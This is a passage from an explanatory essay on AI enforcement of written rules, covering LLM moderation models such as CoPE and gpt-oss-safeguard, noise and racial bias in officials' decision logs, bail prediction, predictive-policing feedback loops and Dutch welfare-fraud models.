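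Willner's explanation is that moderators read the rules once, form a rough idea of them, and apply that idea instead of the rules until a manager corrects them. Few people can work from more than about six pages of policy while making a thousand decisions a day, and outsourced staff at Airbnb, where Willner also worked, stayed for about nine months on average. Existing classifiers then statistically copy the moderators' decisions. They also fall behind the policy, since every change means retraining the moderators and then waiting for them to label thousands of new examples. A language model, by contrast, can apply the written policy itself to each post.

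When Willner and a few engineers at OpenAI tried this with GPT-4, the model matched Willner's own decisions more than 90 percent of the time within a week or two. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with one expert, not with the written rules. Willner also conceded that these models make mistakes and have biases. But a single model's biases stay the same long enough for engineers to study them, while a platform's moderators are always changing.

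### Training a model to follow any policy

A language model that receives a policy may still ignore parts of it. Its training data includes many discussions of hate speech, for instance, so it could label a post by how hateful it seems instead of by what the policy prohibits. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a training method meant to prevent this. CoPE is a small language model that takes a policy and a piece of text and returns a 1 or a 0. Zentropi, the company where Chakrabarti and Willner work, released it openly.

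Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label. The researchers deliberately chose policies that contradict one another, so the same post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another. In each of seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four others ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made versions with small changes, such as removing one group from those a hate speech policy protects.

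The arithmetic from the speeding log shows why this helps. Suppose a post violates half of the policies paired with it in training. A model that ignores the policy can do no better than put the probability of a violation at 0.5, and its penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, every time. Memorizing which posts look bad does not help, because the label depends on the policy. A model that applies the policy can bring the penalty close to zero.

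The method needs policies clear enough to have one right answer for each post. To write them, the researchers had a language model reword each draft without changing its meaning. They used a moderation tool built on GPT-4 to label the same posts under both wordings, and people reviewed the posts where the labels differed. The researchers then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 90 percent. Most of the final labels came from the tool, with human corrections, and none came from a platform's log of past decisions.

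For the test, the researchers used posts and policies that they had kept out of training. They compared CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, and with Llama 3.1, a Meta model of roughly CoPE's size. The figures are F1 scores in percent, for the five areas in which the paper gives results:

| Area | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech (outside dataset) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
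| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on every test, though the researchers estimate it is only about 1 percent of the size. Its lead disappears on the outside dataset, the only one the researchers did not label themselves. The policies also cover only English text and avoid questions about whether a claim is true or what its author intended, which leaves out much of what makes moderation difficult. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn to apply a clear policy it has never seen, but they don't show how it would handle an unclear one.

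OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does the same job but writes out its reasoning before answering. It comes in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with CoPE's 9 billion. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to be right about all of them for an input to count as correct. The larger model was correct on 46.3 percent of inputs and the smaller on 43.6 percent. The general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32 percent, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2 percent.

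These scores look low partly because the marking is all-or-nothing. For example, if a model was right 86 percent of the time on each of five policies and its errors were independent, it would get all five right on about 47 percent of inputs. But the strict measure is reasonable, because someone who posts on a platform with many rules faces all of them at once.

In the same report, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard does from the policy alone, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. So examples can teach a model something about applying a policy that it does not get from the text. But a company can get examples without using an enforcement log, by asking experts what the policy implies for each post. This produces normative labels, which leave out any decision to let a violation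 go.

OpenAI used experts in a similar way to build Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI rewarded the model for matching human experts' correct judgments on policy-labelling tasks, so that it would learn to reason from a policy to a decision. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent on the all-or-nothing test, the highest score in the comparison. The experts' judgments therefore helped train the model to interpret written policies but did not replace those policies.

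Applying a policy in this way also takes a lot of computing power. In some recent product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of the total. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find the relevant content and has Safety Reasoner examine only that.

### Training a model on a written specification

Developers can also train a general model on the rules so that it does not need them in the prompt. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024 to teach chatbots which requests to refuse. A chatbot making that choice is deciding whether a user has broken a rule.

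*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of technical notes, describes how developers train a model to reason from a written safety specification. They first generate examples in which a model's reasoning refers to the specification before it answers. They then train the model to imitate those examples, which teaches it both the content of the specification and how to reason about it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a second model with access to the policies scores them, so the written text also influences the rewards. Because software generates the examples from the specification, the method needs fewer human-labelled answers.

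By October 2025, OpenAI was training its main reasoning models with deliberative alignment, in which a model learns written rules and reasons about them before answering. Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard also reason about rules, but they are given the policy each time they make a decision. An auditor can see exactly which text an AI enforcer of this kind received, whereas a model that learned its rules in training may recall them imperfectly or apply an old version.

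### What a language model adds to the text

All three ways of using a language model face the same objection. The model learned what words mean from an enormous amount of other text before it was given the policy, and it interprets the policy based on that training. The policy's wording alone therefore never determines what the system will do.

The harassment results from Chakrabarti and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Working from the same policies, GPT-4o found only 17 percent of the violations but flagged no posts wrongly. Llama 3.1 found 87 percent, but only 35 percent of the posts it flagged were violations. If 100 posts broke the policy, GPT-4o would flag 17 posts and Llama 3.1 would flag about 249, including about 162 that didn't break it.

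A model's stated reasoning does not remove the problem. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, such as language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret.

Human readers also bring their own understanding to a text. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules required moderators to remove anything else that was "sexually explicit", and according to Iyer's transcript, the moderators began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands. The usual remedy is to write a more precise rule and train people to follow it, and something similar works for models. Training on contradictory policies made CoPE rely less on its own assumptions, although harassment was still its weakest area. On the harassment test, it would flag about 113 posts for every 100 violations, and 78 of those flags would be correct.

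The objection is correct, but written rules still have an advantage over logs because critics can use them to identify a model's mistakes. When GPT-4o misses 83 percent of harassment, a critic can cite the policy and say the model misapplied it. A log-trained model that reproduces the officers' disparity on the road is doing what its builders trained it to do, so the critic needs some other standard to call that a mistake.

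The objection does mean that an agency or platform has to control changes of model as well as changes to its written rules. A platform that replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 could flag about 15 times as many posts for harassment without changing a word of its policy. For users, that would be like one of Rex's unannounced changes to the law. To prevent it, the platform would have to run both models on the same cases before switching and treat a large difference as a change to the rule.

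## Is officials' discretion knowledge, inconsistency or bias?

An officer who lets a speeding driver go may have noticed something that makes a ticket pointless, may be tired, or may go easier on drivers of one race. An agency would want an AI enforcer to learn only from the first kind of decision, but a decision log shows only that the officer didn't write a ticket.

### Four parts of a decision

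Suppose officials set fines in dollars. One way to write the fine that an official gives in a case is

decision = *s* + *b* + *v* + *e*

Here *s* is the standard, the fine the case deserves. It reflects any tacit norm worth keeping, so it can differ from the text of the rule. The shared bias, *b*, might be an extra $20 for one group. The official's severity, *v*, is how far that official's fines run above or below colleagues' fines. Chance, *e*, varies between decisions and averages zero. Severity and chance together make up the noise in a log.

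A model trained to predict fines returns roughly the average fine for each kind of case. Suppose *J* officials share *N* cases of one kind evenly, and severity averages zero across the workforce. The average fine is then *s* + *b*, plus an error with variance

σᵥ²/*J* + σₑ²/*N*

where σᵥ and σₑ are the standard deviations of severity and chance. More cases from the same few officials reduce only the chance part, and it takes more officials to reduce the rest. The bias stays, however large the log is, and the average gives only the sum *s* + *b*, not how much of it is bias.

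The averaging works only if cases reach officials more or less at random. Suppose three officials, with severities of −$30, $0 and +$30, each fine 300 people. Every case deserves $100, and all three officials add $20 for group B. If each official sees 150 people from each group, the average fine is $100 for group A and $120 for group B. But if the severe official works where 80 percent of the people are in group B, and the lenient one works where 80 percent are in group A, group A gets 240 of its 450 fines from the lenient official and only 60 from the severe one. This lowers group A's average by $12 and raises group B's by $12.

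| How cases reach officials | Average fine, group A | Average fine, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $100 | $120 | $20 |
| Severe official works mostly with group B | $88 | $132 | $44 |
| Same postings, but no official is biased | $88 | $112 | $24 |

In the last row, every official treats the two groups identically, yet a model trained on their logged decisions would fine group B $24 more if it could infer the group. Chance accounts for little of this difference, because if it typically moves a single fine by $40, it moves an average of 450 fines by about $2.

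If the log records which official made each decision, builders can remove the distortion by comparing the two groups within each official's cases. They still have to decide how severe the machine should be.

Inconsistency that looks random can also follow a pattern. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018), inspectors found an average of 2.4 violations per visit but cited fewer at each successive stop of the day, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. If a log includes the time of each inspection, a model trained on it can learn to cite fewer violations later in the day.

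### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

The most direct way to measure noise is to have two officials judge the same case. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017) reports a trial that did this with food safety inspectors in King County, Washington. Half the staff, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting premises with a randomly chosen colleague. The two inspectors scored violations separately and then compared notes. They disagreed 60 percent of the time.

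Both inspectors were in the kitchen, so facts missing from the record can't explain much of their disagreement. Ho traces the disagreements to different views of how large a risk was and how the health code applied to it. In one restaurant, two inspectors saw Caesar dressing made with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation. Longer rules might not have helped, since the federal model food code already runs to nearly 800 pages.

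The county used the disagreements to find confusing parts of the code and train inspectors on them. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both halves of the trial had carried out independently. Peer review raised the number of violations cited by 17 to 19 percent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so the group also became more consistent. If those inspectors had been missing real violations, the old log was too lenient on average, and a model trained on it would have been too.

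Some of what inspectors taught one another was practical know-how. Ray Solis, who had 18 years on the job, routinely asked deli managers whether they could take apart their meat slicer, because a slicer can look spotless but be dirty inside. A log of citations would contain the violations Solis found but not the question that uncovered them. But once colleagues had seen him do this, anyone could have written the habit down in a sentence.

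*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that inspectors were more consistent about critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, so the labels for those violations in a training log contain less noise. It also reports that inspectors cited fewer critical violations after the county began posting public ratings, although independent observers found no appreciable change in risky food handling. Inspectors had become more lenient because their decisions now had different consequences.

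### Who gets a break in Florida

Florida highway patrol officers' leniency is unusually easy to see in their speeding tickets. In most counties, a ticket for driving 9 mph over the limit costs $135 and one for 10 mph over costs $205, according to UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing*. Officers typically know how fast a driver was going but can write a lower speed on the ticket. Goncalves and Mello (2021) used this practice in *A Few Bad Apples?* to measure discrimination by individual officers. According to the two economists' summary for EconoFact, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), more than 30 percent of the drivers had tickets for exactly 9 mph over, while less than 1 percent of tickets were for 8 or 10. White drivers got the cheaper ticket 34 percent of the time, and Black and Hispanic drivers 25 percent.

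Speed could explain the gap if minority drivers go faster, but the records show only the speed on the ticket, which an officer may have reduced. About a third of officers almost never give discounts, though, so their tickets show roughly how fast the drivers they stop were going. Goncalves and Mello's 2018 working paper, which covers 1.1 million tickets from 1,591 officers, checks whether lenient and strict officers stop similar drivers. At a given place and time, a driver's characteristics did little to predict whether the officer was lenient, and both kinds of officer wrote about as many tickets per day. Within each area, then, which officer stopped a driver seems to have been more or less random, as the averaging argument requires. Judging by the strict officers' tickets, minority drivers went 1.5 mph faster overall, but only 0.4 mph faster after adjusting for county and individual characteristics.

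The economists then compared how much each group gained from meeting a lenient officer. White drivers were about 6 percentage points more likely than minority drivers to get the discount, and the average rate was 45 percent.

Officers varied widely in how much they discriminated. The most common level of discrimination was zero, but an officer at the 90th percentile favored white drivers by 12.8 percentage points. Sampling error accounts for little of this variation, because the estimates have a standard deviation of 6.8 points across officers, while the typical standard error for one officer is 1.4. The published paper estimates that 42 percent of officers discriminate. The term *b* in the equation is therefore an average across officers with different levels of bias. A model trained on the log would be less biased than the worst officers, but it would apply the average bias to every driver.

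Officers' postings also contribute to the gap. Like the severe official in the example, the least lenient officers disproportionately work in counties with many minority drivers. Removing the 5 percent of officers who discriminated most would barely change the overall gap, but reassigning officers so that minority drivers met the most lenient ones would almost eliminate it. A model trained on the logs with county as an input would reproduce the effect of these postings, even where the officers treat every driver alike because they give nobody a break.

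The data cover only drivers who received a ticket, so they can't show whether officers were also biased in choosing whom to stop or whom to let go with a warning.

### When moderators overrule each other

Reddit moderators can reverse one another's decisions, and some communities publish logs of them. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of these logs from 24 subreddits, ending with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The logs contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, 44 percent of them made by bots. A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposing actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5 percent of all actions.

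In many disputes, a human corrected a bot that had applied a crude rule. In 87 percent of the dispute sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last. In 93 percent of those, the human restored what the bot had removed. One bot deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic looked for the letters "tren". A moderator who restores that comment uses knowledge the filter lacks, but doesn't need much experience to see the mistake.

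The bots' exact share is doubtful. By another count in the paper, only 46 percent of disputed actions belong to cases involving a bot. If each sequence is one case, both figures can be right only if disputes among humans averaged more than 27 actions each.

The 13.5 percent rate probably understates how often moderators would disagree. The 4.3 million actions concern 3.7 million comments, so the great majority of comments drew only one action. "Undisputed" often means no second moderator acted, whereas in King County a second inspector always gave a judgment.

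The log is also only a rough guide to which comments broke a rule. Moderators and bots left usable reasons for only 594,000 comments, and almost 40 percent of comments were in the log because someone had put their whole thread under review. A model trained on such removals could learn to treat harmless comments as violations. Where reasons exist, disputes among moderators are relatively common over trolling and brigading (when users of one subreddit go to another as a group to disrupt it) but rare over formatting rules.

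Alipour and colleagues also tested whether language models could decide these cases from the written rules. They gave six models the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and treated the last action in the log as the correct answer. The 24,000 test cases were half disputed and half undisputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. A coin toss would again score about 0.50.

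| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, bot involved | Disputed, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The models did no better than guessing on disputes between humans. On disputes involving a bot, they did nearly as well as on undisputed human decisions, which fits the idea that many bot disputes are easy corrections. But even the score of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions is poor. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest now available, so newer ones might do better.

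The researchers doubt that better models will be enough. They trained a classifier on the moderators' own decisions and measured how much a comment's text helped to predict the outcome, using

log₂ *p*(outcome | text) − log₂ *p*(outcome).

The text helped the classifier less with decisions that humans disputed than with undisputed ones, so a model trained on logs also struggles with these cases. However, the classifier was given only the comment, while a moderator may have read the whole thread or remembered the user from last week. Decisions would be hard to predict if moderators had information the model lacks, but also if they decided partly at random.

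### Do experienced officials converge?

If discretion rests on knowledge, officials should agree more as they gain experience. In 11,587 pairs of opposing actions on Reddit, the human moderator who reversed the other's decision was on average 51 days more senior. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference among people who may have moderated for years, and senior moderators could be getting the last word because of their rank. Llama 70B, working from the written rules, also agreed slightly more with experienced moderators. Alipour and colleagues estimate that a moderator with two standard deviations more experience than another would agree with the model about 3 percentage points more often.

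King County's inspectors usually worked by themselves, and experience alone had not made them consistent with one another. They became more consistent after watching colleagues and discussing the code.

Convergence shows only that *v* has shrunk, because new officers who learn the job from biased colleagues will also converge. Their agreement will make the bias harder to notice.

### Does leniency follow relevant facts?

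If officials' discretion reflects knowledge, that knowledge should also affect who gets leniency. *Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Goncalves and Mello, 2025) examined this with 1.7 million Florida speeding tickets. Officers' leniency depended only weakly on speed. Drivers who got the full fine had been going 19.1 mph over the limit on average, and those who got a discount had been going an estimated 18.2 mph over. If officers in each county had given as many discounts but considered only speed, the averages would have been 21.5 and 14.8 mph.

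Officers were also picking out worse drivers. If everyone had received the discount, the drivers whom officers fined in full would have committed a new traffic offense within a year about 15 percent more often than the rest, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. The difference was still 3.3 points among drivers of the same gender, race, age group and recent ticket history. So officers were reacting to something else that predicts reoffending, perhaps a driver's attitude or reason for speeding. This is good evidence that they had knowledge that a model trained only on those characteristics would miss.

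The data on new offenses call for some caution because they include only the offenses police catch. Crashes depend less on where police choose to look, and the difference in crashes was smaller. Within a year, 8.1 percent of the fully fined drivers would have had a crash, compared with 7.7 percent of the others.

Despite this knowledge, the officers' discretion made the roads less safe. A full fine had little effect on the drivers who usually got one and more on those who usually got a discount. Goncalves and Mello estimate that ending discounts would cut the reoffending rate by 2.2 percent. Officers with more than 8.4 years of experience showed the same pattern as newer ones. The economists think officers want to punish the drivers who most deserve it, and cite a study of 151 traffic stops in which no officer gave deterrence as the reason for a sanction.

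The officers therefore seem to have used their knowledge well if speeding fines are meant to punish bad drivers, but badly if fines are meant to prevent offenses. Someone has to decide which purpose fines serve before the test can count for or against discretion. Passing the test would not rule out bias either, since officers in the same force both recognized riskier drivers and favored white ones.

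### Does the pattern survive when the group is hidden?

A speed camera reacts to a car's speed, whoever is driving. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* used phone location data from about 46 million trips to estimate who drives on each road in Chicago, and compared the estimates with camera tickets and police stops. On a road where half the drivers are Black, Black drivers accounted for 54 percent of camera tickets and 70 percent of police stops, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024). On a road where half the drivers are white, white drivers accounted for just under 50 percent of camera tickets and less than 20 percent of police stops.

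The difference is large, but the cameras enforced only speed limits, while police stopped drivers for moving violations in general. The researchers also had to measure race differently, taking it from police reports for the stops and estimating it from census data for the camera tickets, as UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains.

Location data from drivers' phones allow a closer comparison. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), Aggarwal and colleagues used 19 million readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. They found that minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket when driving at the same speed. *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025) notes that the Florida Highway Patrol, whose discounts Goncalves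 and Mello studied, did this enforcement. Minority drivers there therefore seem to face bias both in who gets a ticket and in how much it costs. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cautions that the results may not hold beyond Lyft drivers or Florida.

*Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* adjusted speeding stops in ten American cities for how much people drove and sped in each police beat. In Mesa, beats with more non-White residents had more stops than driving behavior would predict, while in Houston they had fewer. The average across the ten cities leaned slightly toward more stops in non-White areas. Because the results vary by city, an agency that wants to correct its own log can't simply borrow an estimate of bias from another city.

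A person's group is harder to hide when officials meet people face to face. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* avoids the need to hide it by studying drivers whom police recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another, which holds the person constant while the perceived group changes. The circumstances of the two stops may still differ, and drivers whose recorded race changes may not be typical.

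If a disparity disappears when officials can't see which group a person belongs to, then the person's group, or something visible along with it, was probably influencing them. This doesn't show which treatment was right. Florida could close its gap in discounts by giving them to everyone or to nobody. A disparity can also survive when the enforcer never sees the driver, because officials choose where enforcement happens. A city that puts most of its speed cameras in Black neighborhoods will ticket more Black drivers, although each camera treats every car alike.

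## What risk-assessment tools learned from enforcement records

Officials' choices about where to look also affect AI enforcers that do not copy officials' decisions. Most risk-assessment tools predict an outcome, such as a missed court date or an incorrect benefit claim, so they face the problem of selective labels, in which officials' decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

### The missing outcomes

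*The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail to illustrate the difficulty. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released.

Let *X* stand for a defendant's recorded features. Let *R* = 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and *Y* = 1 if the defendant would miss court after release. The builders want to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the risk among all defendants with those features. Their data show only P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *R* = 1), the risk among those whom judges released. The two are related by

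P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*) P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *R* = 1) + P(*R* = 0 | *X*) P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *R* = 0)

and the data say nothing about the last probability. Released defendants are a reliable guide to the others only if, among people with the same recorded features, release has nothing to do with risk. That fails as soon as judges make good use of something outside the record.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 40 of them have relatives in the courtroom, which the judge can see but nobody writes down. If all 100 were released, 4 of those 40 would miss court, as would 24 of the other 60, so the true rate of missed court dates is 28 percent. If the judge releases only the 40 with relatives present, a model trained on the results will predict a 10 percent rate for anyone with this record. A court that trusted the model and released all 100 would expect 10 missed dates and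 get 28. Nobody could detect the error from the data, because they include no outcomes for the 60 people in jail. Based on the data alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 64 percent.

Bias against a group can make it look safer in the records. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 defendants like these, and judges release everyone in group A but only those in group B who have relatives present. The recorded risk is then 28 percent for group A and 10 percent for group B. A model that can infer the group will rate group B as safer because judges were harsher to it. In policing, the error tends to run the other way. Patrolling a neighborhood creates records of crime, whereas jailing a defendant prevents a record of a missed court date, so the places that police watch most closely look worse.

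### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017; final version 2018) compared a model with judges despite the missing outcomes. Their study covers 758,027 defendants whom New York City police arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the main model predicts only that. Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained the model on released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record but not their race.

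The model and the judges disagreed most about the riskiest people. Judges released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated most likely to miss court, and 56.3 percent of those they released did miss it. The judges might have recognized the risk and accepted it because they were reluctant to jail anyone. To test this, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges, who are assigned defendants more or less at random. If strict judges ranked defendants as the model does, they would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the riskiest of those a lenient judge releases. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the next fifth jailed an extra 6.6 percent of defendants. All of these could have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only a third did.

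The same comparison avoids much of the selective labels problem. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of their defendants, so outcomes are known for all of those people. The researchers could then simulate jailing some of them, since a person in jail cannot skip court. The second most lenient fifth had 9.9 percent fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth. Jailing the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have cut missed dates by 20.1 percent.

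Releasing people whom judges had jailed is harder to simulate. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, the step that goes wrong in the example of the relatives. With these estimates, the model could have cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 42 percent without more missed dates. The results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that the model could not. The comparison between lenient and strict judges is still better evidence, because it doesn't require filling in missing outcomes. It assumes that lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting risk, and the researchers found evidence supporting that assumption.

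Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on judges' past decisions to predict whether a judge would release a defendant. When they simulated releasing defendants in order of that probability, the policy outperformed the judges by a wide margin. Goldberg had found a similar result with models of psychologists, on a much smaller scale. If judges depart from their usual pattern because they know something useful about a defendant, a model based only on that pattern should do worse than the judges. It did better, so the researchers concluded that the departures were mostly noise, perhaps from a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance. This supports the case for learning from past decisions. Unlike much enforcement data, the records of missed court dates also provide a check that does not come from the judges.

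Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, later studied the same New York data and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. Many judges may still predict risk reasonably well.

Bail also suits a prediction model unusually well, because the law gives judges one thing to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against applying their result to sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. A model that predicts reoffending better than a judge could therefore still recommend worse sentences.

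### Patrols and the crimes they record

The Los Angeles police and other American forces have used a program called PredPol to choose where to patrol. It adapts a model of earthquakes. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in that area, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. PredPol learns only from recorded incidents, so it predicts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

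In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on public health data. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods. PredPol replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not use any real PredPol predictions. Both objections fairly limit what the study shows about PredPol, but in its reply the company accepted that drug records are a poor guide to drug crime.

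Lum and Isaac also simulated feeding the crimes that patrols discover back into the data. The predictions moved further from the estimated rate of drug use, and the algorithm kept sending police to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this mathematically, using an urn that contains a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every morning, the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that color.

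Suppose the districts have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with two red balls and one black. Police should ideally divide their time equally, but district A's long-run share of patrols is random. It follows a beta distribution in which the probability of a share below *x* is *x*². District A therefore has a 75 percent chance of getting more than half the patrols and a 36 percent chance of getting more than four-fifths. The only cause is one extra crime in the initial records. Collecting more data does not help, because police gather it in each district in proportion to the crimes already recorded there.

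Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. When a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. Police had recorded 609 drug incidents in the area with the most and 7 in an area chosen at random, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. In proportion to drug use, the first area should have received 61 percent of patrols, but in the simulation it received almost all of them.

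Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because residents report them regardless of where police patrol. For Oakland's two areas with the most incidents, the paper's formula gives the busier one about 60 percent of patrols if reported and discovered crimes count equally, compared with the correct share of 57 percent. The runaway result therefore depends mainly on crimes that only police discover, such as drug offenses. However, PredPol itself still seemed vulnerable in the researchers' simulations, even with many reported crimes.

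"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding some of the discovered crimes before the program sees them, with a larger share discarded in districts that police patrol more often. Suppose police spend 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and find a crime on one day in ten in each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. If each crime in A is kept with a probability of 10 percent and each crime in B with a probability of 90 percent, an average of 0.9 crimes remain from each district, and the data show equal rates. In general, if *p* is district A's share of patrols and λ_A and λ_B are the districts' crime rates, the expected additions to the data are *p*(1 − *p*)λ_A for A and (1 − *p*)*p*λ_B for B, so the ratio between them depends only on the crime rates. In the paper's simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the correct ratio, though they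 still fluctuated a good deal.

The correction accounts only for how often police visit a district. It assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate once there, and that residents everywhere report crime equally readily. If officers search more people in one district, or residents of another have stopped calling the police, discarding records will not correct for it. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail in such cases.

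### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Welfare offices have a similar problem, because they find violations mainly among the people they investigate. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking benefit rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year, sometimes by visiting their homes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, and the city released training data by mistake. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The training label recorded whether an investigation had found a violation, without distinguishing fraud from honest mistakes.

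The training data covered people the city had investigated at random, after anonymous tips, or because the model itself had flagged them. The data also included people from themed investigations, for example of all the young men on welfare in one neighborhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent of those the city had chosen at random.

An inflated average might not matter much, because Rotterdam used the scores only to rank people, but differences between the routes matter more. Suppose 60 percent of tips and 30 percent of themed investigations lead to a violation, for men and women alike. If 80 percent of the women in the data came from tips and 80 percent of the men came from themed investigations, 54 percent of the women and 36 percent of the men will have violations on record. A model trained without data on the route will give women higher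 risk scores.

Rotterdam's dataset also included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up almost 7 percent of welfare recipients, so a representative dataset would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important input, and being young raised a person's score.

To find out what else raised scores, Lighthouse Reports made copies of the data in which everyone had the same value for a feature. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone was recorded as speaking poor Dutch as when everyone was recorded as speaking good Dutch. It flagged a quarter more people when everyone was recorded as a woman than when everyone was recorded as a man. Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcome labels, so it could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

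Rotterdam's own evaluation found that its risk-assessment model was only 50 percent better than choosing people at random. At the 21 percent rate in the random sample, that would mean about 32 violations for every 100 people investigated. The city changed the model's inputs four times but could not remove the bias, and it stopped using the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made a more careful attempt. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding more who should not receive the benefit, so it screened new applications with a model called Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded an applicant's gender or ethnic background. But the city again took its training data from past investigations. The label, "investigation worthy", was an official's judgment, and the city admitted it was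 open to subjective interpretation. Smart Check was therefore closer to a log-trained model than most risk tools.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of how the original model treated people with and without Dutch citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
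|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

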